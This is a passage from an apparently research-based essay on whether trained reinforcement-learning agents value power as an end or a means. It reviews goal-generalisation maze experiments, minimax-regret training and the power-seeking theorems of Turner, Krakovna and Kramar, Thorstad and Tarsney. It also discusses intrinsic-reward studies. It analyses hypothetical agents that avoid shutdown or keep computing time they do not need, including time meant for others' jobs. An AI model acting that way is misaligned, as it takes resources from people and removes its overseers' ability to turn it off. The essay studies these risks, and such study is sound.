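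### Preferences among unfamiliar objects

A simpler test is whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. Brown and Young (2026) ran this test in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using far more agents than the early experiments. Each agent sees an image of an 8-by-8 maze containing an object, such as a red cross. It earns 1 for reaching the object, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The training objects come in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), making 12 in all.

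Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. In a second stage, they trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 more agents. The main analysis covers these 108 agents. Another 190 agents also had distractors (objects that earned nothing) in training, for a total of 298.

For the tests, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. They added a fourth colour and two more shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran 100 episodes with each pair. Nothing in training determined what an agent should do with, say, a green cross and a blue circle. It might have wandered, or its preferences might have been circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

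The agents mostly did neither. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players, in which a player with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of the time. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each of the rest. The predictions were right for 89.73% of these held-out pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

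That figure leaves out pairs in which the two objects' rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. It also includes some pairs with an object that the agent had trained on, and those pairs should be easier to predict. But most pairs contained only objects that had never been the agent's goal. An agent trained on a single goal had that goal in only 23 of the 276 pairs, and an agent trained on two different goals had at least one of them in 45.

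The result counts against the strongest form of the habits-only view, since a set of unrelated habits would not produce a consistent ranking. It is still consistent with a milder form, because an agent with a habit of approaching crosses and a weaker habit of approaching red things would also rank objects consistently. All the tests also took place in the same kind of maze, so they couldn't show whether goals change from one kind of environment to another.

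The rankings reflected what each agent had trained on. Shape generally influenced them more than colour did, the reverse of the yellow gem result, but there were exceptions. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds. Black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence. Brown and Young attribute the importance of shape to the type of image network they used.

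Goals from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond made the agent value red more, but it never valued crosses nearly as much as an agent that started with the red cross.

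### Predicting preferences from training history

If goals come from the features that training rewarded, someone who knows the training history should be able to predict an agent's preferences without testing it. Brown and Young's method for this, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

The simulation describes each object by its features, such as "red" and "cross", out of ten possible colours and shapes. The value of an object to the agent is v = φ · Sw, where φ is the object's description and w is the agent's ten numbers. S is a table, the same for every agent, that controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to others. The probability that the agent goes for a lone object, rather than reaching nothing, is P = eᵛ / (1 +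 eᵛ).

To simulate a stage of training, the method repeatedly adjusts w to increase P + τh(P) for the goal object. The function h is entropy, which is largest when P is one half, so this term stops P from climbing all the way to 1. Without a distractor, the adjustments stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. A complete stage therefore has the effect

new w = old w + [(1/τ − v) / |Sᵀφ|²] · Sᵀφ

where v is the goal's value before the stage begins. The second stage starts from the numbers that the first one left. An outer calculation then tunes S, τ and a common starting value, 57 numbers altogether, until the simulated choices match the observed ones as closely as possible.

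The fitted numbers reproduce the results for the red cross and the red diamond. The fitted τ is 0.698, so a fully trained goal has a value of 1.43. If the agent starts from zero and trains on a red cross, a blue cross ends with a value of 0.90 and a red ring with 0.35, so the agent favours shape over colour. If it trains on a red diamond instead, a blue diamond ends with a value of 0.60 and a red ring with 0.68, so it slightly favours colour.

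The formula also explains why old goals persist. After training on a blue diamond, the simulated agent values it at 1.43. A second stage of training, on a red cross, lowers that value only to 1.30, because the two objects share no features and the second stage has no blue diamonds, so nothing discourages the agent from pursuing them. If the first object is instead a red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 0.60 before the second stage, because both are red, and so it has less left to learn. After that stage, the cross shape adds 0.36 to an object's value, compared with 0.97 for an agent trained only on the red cross.

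Brown and Young compared the full method with simpler versions. The loss in this table measures the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better.

| Version | Loss, all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents only | Correct about which object the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 | 79.0% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 78.6% |
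| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 71.7% |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The accuracy figures measure only how often the agent reached one object rather than the other. When Brown and Young also counted episodes in which it reached neither, the full method's accuracy was 87.71%. The method is fairly good. Its most impressive results are in the second column, where it made useful predictions about two-stage agents after seeing only one-stage ones. Knowing the whole history helped a good deal, but knowing its order added little. Order matters when two goals share a feature, so the method may not yet describe that effect properly.

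Colour and shape explain much, but not all, of what these agents did. Even scores fitted separately to each agent's choices have a loss of 0.092, the lowest possible for any method that predicts from a single ranking. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, with one algorithm and one type of network, so the rankings may not carry over to other systems.

### Training against the worst case

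Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how to remove an unintended goal. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000, and an agent that always heads for the corner scores 1 in those mazes and 0 in the remaining one. Its average is 0.999, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may never correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if mazes that separate the two goals are rare enough compared with the precision of training, a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal counts as good enough.

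They propose training on regret instead, which is the best possible score in a maze minus the agent's score. A second algorithm, the adversary, searches for mazes where regret is high, and the agent trains on those. In the example, the agent's regret is 0 in 999 mazes and 1 in the last, so the adversary keeps choosing the last one until the agent learns to look for cheese. The method is called "minimax regret" because it aims to minimise the maximum regret. If training gets within some margin of that minimum and the agent can see the whole maze, its score is guaranteed to be within the same margin of the best possible score on any mixture of those mazes.

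Choosing the mazes with the lowest scores, instead of the highest regret, fails because in some mazes walls cut the cheese off completely. Every agent scores 0 in these mazes and learns nothing from them, but an adversary that selects for low scores still picks them. In one of the experiments, they made up around 80% of the adversary's stored mazes in most conditions. Selecting for regret avoids this problem because the best possible score in an unsolvable maze is also 0, so the regret is 0.

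The experiments used three tasks. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the agent's input repeated the dish's position six times to make the dish easier to learn. The third was a version of keys and boxes. Ordinary training on a fixed mixture of mazes produced the wrong goal in the corner and keys tasks until about 10% of the mazes separated the two goals. In the dish task, 1% was enough to produce the right goal. In the corner task, every regret-based method produced the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower percentages.

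The results depended heavily on the adversary. The strongest adversary could make altered copies of difficult mazes and calculated the best possible score exactly. It worked well in all three tasks, even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals. In more realistic conditions, the adversary has to estimate the best possible score from the highest score achieved so far. This estimate was misleading in the keys task because the agent rarely did well by chance when boxes were scarce. Training with the adversary that altered mazes then worked less well than ordinary training.

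Minimax regret training can only remove a goal that lowers the agent's reward in some maze. An agent that always goes to the corner misses the cheese when it is elsewhere, so the adversary can find mazes that expose this goal. But a preference for empowerment too mild to reduce the agent's reward leaves its regret at zero in every maze, so even a perfect adversary could not find a maze that trains it away. Minimax regret is therefore good at making agents do their tasks, but we can infer little from it about what else they might value.

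### What the agents had to choose from

In all of these experiments, the agent could pursue an object or place with some connection to its training task. None gave it a separate choice between an object and greater control, so none could show whether it had also learned to value control.

Brown and Young's design would tend to hide any such preference. They placed the objects at random and averaged over 100 episodes, so a preference for open ground would look like noise. Training also discouraged lingering, since ten extra steps cancelled the whole reward for reaching the goal. To detect it, an experimenter would have to offer a better-connected place as an alternative to an object.

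When the cheese was elsewhere, Langosco and colleagues' maze agents still went to the corner where it had been during training. Corners usually offer few routes onward, so if the agents valued having options, they valued reaching that corner more.

Those who expect agents to value power can reply that the training was far too narrow to test their claim, since Turner and Ngo both assume varied tasks in their arguments. The reply is fair, but those who make it concede that their claim doesn't cover an agent trained on a single task where power is of little use.

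More variety in training doesn't automatically make goals more abstract, either. When experimenters moved the coin around, the agent's goal came closer to the intended one, which was still the coin. But this variety was within a single task, where the same object earned the reward every time. When the tasks themselves vary, no single object always earns the reward. Brown and Young's agents provide slight evidence of what happens then. Those whose goals had included a wider range of colours and shapes went on to pursue more kinds of object, but the agents still typically left most objects alone.

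## The case that power remains a means

An agent can gain a lot of power without valuing it. An agent that cares only about its task will get computing time if the task requires it, and won't otherwise. On this view, the power an agent gathers depends on its situation and its goal, so an observer who sees many agents gathering power learns more about their situations than about their values.

The most precise support for this view comes from theorems that people usually cite as a warning about power-seeking AI. Under important assumptions, the theorems do justify the warning, but the power-seeking they describe is always a means to some other goal.

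### Three outcomes against one

Suppose an agent has to choose between "off", which leads to a single end state, and "on", from which it can go to any one of three others. It stays forever in whichever end state it enters. We don't know its goal, so we treat the reward of each end state as an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the best one can be reached from "on" is 3/4. The agent will therefore choose "on" for three-quarters of the goals it might have, although none of those goals rewards staying on for its own sake.

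The average reward is also higher for "on". "Off" is worth 1/2 on average, while "on" is worth 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers. If "on" led to two end states, its average would be 2/3, and with n end states it would be n/(n + 1).

None of this means that any particular agent values being on for its own sake. If "off" is worth 0.5 to an agent and the best outcome available after "on" is worth 0.9, the agent will accept a loss of up to 0.4 to stay on. If the values are 0.9 and 0.6, it will accept a loss of up to 0.3 to switch itself off. The number of outcomes available after "on" makes no difference to either agent. If the two worst of the three disappeared, the first agent would lose nothing, whereas an agent that valued options for themselves would count it as a loss.

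Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general versions of this result. (Alex Turner, the lead author, later argued that agents may come to value power for its own sake.) The proofs start with any assignment of rewards to states and count the ways of rearranging it, so the rewards don't need to be independent or evenly spread. There are 24 ways to arrange four different rewards, of which 6 put the highest behind "off" and 18 put it behind "on". "Most goals" means most of these rearrangements. The 2021 theorems guarantee only that the larger set of options is best in at least as many rearrangements as the smaller one, and the three-to-one ratio follows from later work.

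The theorems apply to environments with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and to agents that follow the best possible policy for their goal. They also require a symmetry: the larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one once we relabel the states.

The symmetry is easy to find for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, because any single end state has many alternatives. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man. If we keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the score with an arbitrary reward function, it is usually best not to walk straight into a ghost. The same result implies that a robot will tend not to idle forever at any one spot in a room. Shutdown differs from those spots only in that the robot can't leave it, so a robot that doesn't want to end up there has to avoid it completely.

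Keeping options open can also be harmless. Turner and colleagues point out that the best policies for most goals would avoid immediately breaking a vase, since a broken vase leaves fewer possible futures.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward the agent could obtain from it, taken over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over goals R, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

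Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s under goal R, and V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy for that goal would collect from s onwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate γ, which lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the worked case, "on" has a power of 3/4 and "off" has 1/2.

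Empowerment also ranks "on" above "off", at 1.58 bits to 0, but it measures something different from POWER. Doubling the number of end states always adds one bit of empowerment. POWER rises by less each time, from 0.75 with 3 end states to 0.86 with 6 and 0.92 with 12, because an agent that can already choose among six outcomes gains little from six more.

Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead the agent looks, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which its value keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. In another example, two positions have equal empowerment however far ahead the agent looks, though only one lets the agent secure an early reward and a later one independently. They accept that measuring empowerment over whole trajectories might fix this. POWER avoids these problems, but someone has to decide which goals to average over.

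This definition of power does not guarantee that the best policy seeks it. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which moving north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and moving north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. But north is the best move for only a third of randomly drawn goals, because for most goals it is a detour. This case separates means from ends more clearly than the shutdown examples do, because an agent that wanted power for its own sake would go north whatever its task, while one that used power as a means would go north only when that was the best route to its goal.

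An agent may also explore for purely instrumental reasons, because learning can increase its power even when the environment stays the same. Some sequence of choices would lead you to buy a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest measuring a bounded agent's power by the policies it knows. In their example there are five end states, two of which are almost impossible to find, and each end state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random gets 1/2 on average. Once it knows how to reach three of the end states it gets 3/4, and if it could reach all five it would get 5/6.

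### From perfect agents to trained ones

Trained policies are rarely optimal, so it matters how much of the result holds without assuming optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces that assumption with a weaker one, retargetability. A decision process is retargetable if changing its inputs, such as the rewards, can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

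Their example is a Pac-Man who can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Suppose these are worth 10, 5 and 0 to him, so he chooses to die. If we swap the value of death with that of either fruit, he survives. These two swaps turn every arrangement of values that leads to death into two that lead to survival, and they never produce the same arrangement twice, so at least two-thirds of the arrangements lead to survival.

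This argument doesn't require Pac-Man to compare outcomes. One of Turner and Tadepalli's decision-makers takes a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. It survives for five of the six numbers, but nobody would say that it wants to live. Even a process that picks one of the three endings at random survives two times in three. So a statistical tendency towards survival or power can exist without any goal, let alone a final goal of having power.

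Retargetability fails most obviously in a process that always picks death, but it also fails when an algorithm is too weak. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game about exploring a temple, many more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most goals about the final screen require leaving the room. But DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves, whatever the rewards for keys or swords. Go-Explore, published in 2021, explores much better, so changing those rewards probably would change where its agent goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable and therefore produce more power-seeking agents.

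That may well be true, but retargetability is a property of the training process, not the finished agent. The theorem describes what happens across many possible reward settings, and designers don't choose one at random. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward. A reward for labelling photographs correctly is one specific setting, and it could easily be one that gives the agent no reason to seek power.

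Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to make the result apply more closely to a single trained agent. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In CoinRun, the platform game where the coin was always at the end of the level, the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". They assume that the agent has learned a goal drawn uniformly at random from this set.

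The agent now faces a new situation where it can either shut down or continue, and from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. Training never tested the rewards of these new states, so we can rearrange them in any way and the goal will still be compatible with training. The agent earns the reward for shutting down only once, but it can visit some of the other states repeatedly. If a goal still favours shutdown, it must give shutdown a higher reward than any of these recurring states. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of a recurring state makes the agent prefer to continue, because it can then earn the higher reward repeatedly. With n recurring states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, which is 90% when there are nine recurring states.

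The agent also has to give enough weight to the future. A recurring state adds to n only if its discounted visits total more than 1. If the agent reaches the state at step 10 and stays there forever, those visits count as about 3.9 immediate visits when γ is 0.9, but only 0.004 when γ is 0.5.

Of the theorems discussed here, this one comes closest to describing an agent trained on a narrow task, but its result depends mostly on the random draw, which treats the agent's values in new situations as unrelated to what training rewarded. In Brown and Young's maze agents, the colours and shapes rewarded in training predicted much of how the agents ranked unfamiliar objects. An agent whose values generalise from familiar features might avoid shutdown with a probability above or below n/(n + 1), depending on what shutdown looks like to it.

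Krakovna and Kramar would like others to relax some of their simplifying assumptions, including the random draw and the assumption that no reward is negative. The second assumption fails in those same mazes, where the agent loses reward for extra steps. An agent that expects to keep losing reward has a reason to end the episode.

Even if we grant all of this theorem's assumptions, the learned goal is a set of rewards for states, and the agent avoids shutdown to reach the states it values. One of the many possible goals assigns a high reward to every state in which the agent is running, so that the agent values being on for its own sake, but the proof gives that goal no special weight.

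### What would help and what an agent will do

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questioned how much we can learn from these theorems about the danger from AI. His later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), separates two claims that writers on instrumental convergence often treat as one: that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will pursue it. Thorstad is sure that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people.

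The gap between these claims is widest for agents that care about several things. An agent that cares only about coins has no other concern to stop it from taking whatever would get it more coins. Thorstad disputes a stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorems on shutdown don't establish that, because an agent can resist being turned off without wanting control over anybody. Turner and colleagues say they don't formally understand when seeking power in their sense would take power away from others.

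Thorstad's best objection is that the argument depends on how many end states each option leads to. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine end states against the three behind "on", and we draw each reward independently as before, then the best outcome is in Dreamland with probability 9/12. The same reasoning that showed most agents avoiding shutdown now shows most agents choosing Dreamland.

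Anyone who finds this absurd will reply that a sensible agent would value all nine states about equally, so they should count as one. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but notes that it gives up the style of argument behind the theorems. Counting states is informative only if the differences between them matter to the agent's goal, and the theorems don't specify which differences matter. Ji and colleagues found the same weakness in empowerment. The objection still allows a more modest argument that the outcomes available to a running agent probably differ in ways that matter to many goals. That is a substantive claim about goals, and people could defend it with evidence.

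Thorstad also questions why we should care what an agent would do if its values were rearranged. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, how often training produces a power-seeking goal depends on how training works, which the theorems don't model. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that the goal is drawn at random is a guess about how training works.

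In *Instrumental divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a related conclusion by asking what we can predict about a rational agent when we assume very little about its desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that such an agent may favour choices that leave it more options, but that disempowering people could reduce its options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The agent might also need a stronger bias, towards making its options as secure as possible, before it tried to control everything that could threaten it.

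### Whether power can rank an agent's options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence but finds a limit to what it can predict. Instead of a reinforcement-learning setting, he considers an agent that chooses among lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). If one option offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually offers at least as wide a range as death, because a surviving agent can still do nothing.

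Gallow had warned that some definitions make the value of power a tautology, for example if "power" means being able to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up. Tarsney admits that his results are elementary, but they do imply that an agent may take risks to gain power. In the worked case, the agent values "off" at 0.5 and the best alternative at 0.9. If trying to stay on brings a risk of an outcome worth nothing, the agent will accept any risk below about 44%. An agent can therefore be willing to run large risks for power while wanting it only as a means.

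Most real options don't include one another so neatly, because each closes off something that the other leaves open. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents with randomly generated goals. His proof compares two kinds of control, which are easier to follow with ten possible outcomes:

| | Rule out any one outcome; the rest have a chance of 1/9 each | Raise any one outcome to 1/4; the rest have a chance of 1/12 each |
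|---|---|---|
| Agent content with every outcome but one | 1 | 11/12 |
| Agent content with only one outcome | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The figures are each agent's chance of getting an outcome it is content with. The easily pleased agent wants to avoid the one bad result, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good result. We can't say which option gives more power until we know something about the agents' goals. If goals determine what counts as useful power, we should expect agents trained on different tasks to seek different things.

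The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It would appeal to nearly any agent unless getting it required a very large sacrifice or the agent already expected to do well without it. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about future systems that have a real chance of dominating the world than about systems that must coexist with many rivals. It predicts very little about an agent in a maze that can either fetch a coin or stand in the middle of the floor.

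### When a means stops helping

This position has practical appeal because an agent pursues a means only within limits. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) imagine a baker whose only goal is to make one cake, and who doesn't care if the oven melts afterwards. They argue that a subgoal is different because the agent's other goals limit how it pursues the subgoal. If the baker had to fetch flour first, melting the oven in the process would make the flour useless, since the baker needs the oven to make the cake.

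Suppose an agent has three jobs that need 4, 3 and 3 hours on a machine with 10 hours available. If it wants computing time only to finish the jobs, it will use 4 hours on the first and leave 6 for the other two. But if part of the agent wanted computing time for its own sake, that part would have no reason to release any of it.

However, the limits protect only what the agent's own goals need. If the last 3 hours were for somebody else's job and the agent didn't care about that job, wanting computing time only as a means wouldn't stop it from taking them. A means can also stay useful indefinitely. An agent that wants to finish three jobs will eventually have no use for more computing time, but an agent that wants to finish as many jobs as possible may always have a use for more. It could then behave much like an agent that wants computing time as an end.

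The clearest behavioural difference between valuing something as a means and valuing it as an end appears when it stops serving another goal. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know it is gone. An agent that holds power or knowledge as a means should let it go when its task is finished and no other is coming, or when keeping it hinders the agent's goals more than it helps them.

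This prediction assumes that the agent reassesses what would help. The optimal policies in the theorems do this by definition, because a different goal gives a different policy. A trained network may not do this, and could keep acquiring computing time it no longer needs, much as the agents in the keys-and-boxes experiment kept collecting keys. An agent treats power as a means only if it can detect when that power has stopped being useful, and training encourages it to learn this only if some training situations include power that isn't worth having.

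## Whether an abstract objective is easier to learn than the task

An agent that simply liked power could skip the work of judging whether power is still useful. This is one reason to think abstract objectives may be easier to learn than the goals designers have in mind, and so to expect agents to learn them. They might be easier because they give the agent feedback sooner than the task does, because they have a shorter description, or because one abstract objective can serve in many tasks that would otherwise each need their own goal. The evidence about quick feedback is the most direct, but it comes from experiments that differ from ordinary training in an important way.

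### Feedback that arrives sooner

A beginner learns nothing from a reward at the end of a long level until it happens to get there, whereas a reward for going somewhere new can arrive at almost every step. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a way to find out which rewards help most. They separate fitness, which measures how well an agent does over its whole lifetime, from the reward that the agent learns from. A program tries out many reward functions. For each one it creates new agents that know nothing, lets each learn from that reward for a lifetime in an environment drawn from some set, and records their fitness. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average:

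r* = arg max over r of the average, over environments, of F(h)

Here h is the history of an agent that learned from reward r, and F(h) is the fitness it achieved. Fitness itself is one of the candidate reward functions, so the best candidate can't do worse than rewarding fitness directly. The experiments show when the best reward function does better and what it rewards.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry, and eating relieves hunger for one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after drinking it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if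 it wasn't, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst in this way, but the size of the penalty mattered a great deal. With some other reward functions, agents spent far more time not thirsty but ate too little.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer 2010 article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reports a similar search over 54,000 reward functions. This time the food was in two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. In one condition, however, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function still gave a hungry agent a slightly higher reward when a box was half-open than in other situations (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents therefore spent the first half of their lives opening boxes for no benefit, and when food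 appeared they already knew where to go and what to do.

In both results, a means becomes rewarding in itself because that helps a learner with a short life. But the means are water and boxes, which are tied to the task. The candidate reward functions could refer only to hunger, thirst and the state of the boxes, so none of them could express an abstract objective.

Another experiment in the 2010 article did include an abstract candidate. Three corridors lead off the left-hand side of a 3-by-3 grid, and a worm lies at the far end of one. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see a worm until it is standing on it. The possible rewards were weighted sums of a term for having just eaten and a novelty term equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this place. The novelty term is 0 if the agent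 repeats an action immediately and 0.9 if it waits ten steps. This term doesn't depend on worms and would make sense in any environment.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did much worse than chance. It planned with a model of the world that assumed its current observation contained everything relevant, so it kept expecting food where it had once found some, and got stuck. An agent also rewarded for taking actions it had neglected searched the corridors systematically. This lasting reward for novelty led it to eat several hundred more worms, which was all the designers cared about.

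Empowerment was not among the candidates and would probably have done badly, so this result does not support it. From the middle of the left-hand side, the agent can be in four different places after one step, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. At the end of a corridor it can only step back or stay put, which gives it 1 bit, or about 1.58 bits if there is a worm to eat. The worms are always in the places with the least empowerment. An agent that sought control would therefore have stayed away from the worms that an agent seeking novelty kept finding, even though arguments about power-seeking often group knowledge and control together.

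### How the advantage depends on the agent's limits

A bounded agent is one with limited memory, planning depth, learning time or knowledge. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a substitute reward helps because of these limits. They reused the three corridors but let the agent see the worm, and varied the number of steps it could plan ahead from 0 to 9. Reaching the worm never required planning more than 8 steps ahead. If the worm was beyond the agent's planning range, an agent rewarded only for eating had no basis for choosing one direction over another.

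Rewarding the agent for neglected actions made no difference at depth 0, where it acted at random whatever its reward, or at depth 8 or more, where it could plan all the way to the worm and already behaved optimally. At depths in between, the added reward helped greatly, and in some cases was worth at least two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues expect that loosening other kinds of limit would also make the benefit rise and then fall, and conjecture that an unbounded agent never benefits from a reward that differs from its designer's goal.

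If they are right, greater ability weakens this reason for abstract objectives, as long as the task stays the same. But people give more capable agents longer tasks. An agent that can plan 50 steps ahead in a task of 5,000 steps may need a substitute as much as the agent in the corridors did.

The useful substitute also depends on the agent's limitation. In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the agent couldn't tell apart two squares in a dark room at the centre of the grid. It did best with a reward that penalised situations where its predictions were poor, which led it to take the long way round the room. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for an agent rewarded only for eating. The same reward function also worked in a second environment, where a fan blew the agent away from its food. The agent ate 0.0782 worms per step there, close to the 0.0806 it ate with a reward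 function chosen for that environment, and more than double the 0.0335 it ate when rewarded only for eating.

That is direct evidence for reuse, because a reward based on the agent's own ignorance also helped on a problem that its designers had not chosen it for. However, both problems were small grids, and the agent had the same kind of faulty model in each. When the task was to swing a jointed arm until its tip rose above a line, the substitute reward that helped was the height of the tip. That reward has no use outside the task, but the researchers had not included anything more abstract in the search.

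### Rewards learned by gradient

A search over a short list of candidate rewards can't find a reward that nobody put on the list. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) replaced the list with a neural network that takes in the agent's history so far in its lifetime and outputs a reward. They trained the network by gradient ascent across many lifetimes. The gradient measures how a small change in the reward network would alter the agent's policy over its next several updates, and how the altered policy would affect the agent's total task reward over its remaining life. Each new agent starts with a random policy, and only the reward network carries over from one lifetime to the next.

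The network learned to reward novelty only temporarily, although it could have rewarded it permanently. In one test, each lifetime had 200 episodes and an invisible goal in a fixed place. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight there. Standard novelty bonuses kept the agent exploring after exploration had stopped being useful.

Another test had three objects. The value of A was fixed for each lifetime between −1 and 1, B was always worth 0 or less, and C was worth between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led agents to try A and C, avoid B throughout, and then settle on whichever of A and C was better. In a version where A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward began to discourage the agent's settled routine a few episodes before the swap, which made the agent more ready to change.

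These results fit the view that knowledge is a means to an end. The learned rewards encouraged exploration only while it could help the agent. They could do this because the network kept a record of the agent's life, and performance fell when Zheng and colleagues restricted the network to the current step. An agent without such a record may have to rely on a cruder liking for novelty that never goes away, like the one in the corridors.

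Zheng and colleagues describe a reward as knowledge of what to do and a policy as knowledge of how to do it. Their learned rewards still worked when they reversed the agent's controls, added diagonal moves or switched to a different learning algorithm. Policies trained on the same family of tasks did poorly with reversed controls. So an objective can be more reusable than a policy, which is part of the case for abstract objectives. But when the controls stayed the same, a single policy with memory, trained across whole lifetimes with RL², did better than the learned reward. It learned to explore and then exploit without anyone choosing a reward for exploration.

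### Choosing a reward and training a policy

Each of these experiments has an inner process, which trains an agent on a given reward, and an outer process, which compares or adjusts rewards according to how well the resulting agents do. Ordinary training on a narrow task has only the inner process. The designers choose the reward, such as 10 for a coin, and training adjusts a policy to earn it. No step compares an agent rewarded for boxes with one that isn't and keeps the better reward.

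The finding that curiosity is the best reward for a learner does not imply that a trained policy will be curious. The outer process selects rewards for how much they help a beginner, whereas a finished policy for a fixed environment has nothing left to discover.

The gap is narrower for some agents. A network might plan only a few steps ahead as it acts, and evaluate the end of each plan by some internal measure of how good the situation is. Training on the task could shape this measure, much as the outer process shaped the reward of the agent with limited planning depth. An agent that keeps learning in context after training ends, like Steinhardt's long-serving assistant, also resembles the inner learner. In both cases, training might lead the agent to value useful means, whether abstract or specific.

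Even then, gradient descent searches differently from a process that tries 54,000 alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues say that it can reach a learned algorithm only if a path of small changes leads there and performance improves along most of the path. An empowerment objective needs a forecast of where each sequence of actions leads, a measure of how many different results those sequences produce, and a preference for higher values. The forecast helps the agent get coins, but the measure adds no reward until the policy uses it, and by then "approach the coin" may already earn most of the available reward.

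### Short to state, slow to compute

The argument from description length is that training tends to favour simple solutions, so a brief objective should have an advantage over a complicated one. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a training environment that contains one long, complicated maze. A list of every turn would be long, while a method for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. If training selects strongly for short programs, it may produce a program that solves all mazes, even though that program was trained on only one.

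Here the method becomes general, but the objective stays the same. The path-finder still needs a destination, and "the exit" or "the coin" is enough. Much of the appeal of the simplicity argument for empowerment comes from confusing a general method with a general objective.

The same distinction applies to a small model in which Hubinger and colleagues ask when training will build an internal search process. Let P be the total effort that training can spend, f(x) the part of it needed to build a search process that contributes x in every situation, and N the number of situations that need different behaviour. The effort that benefits each situation is

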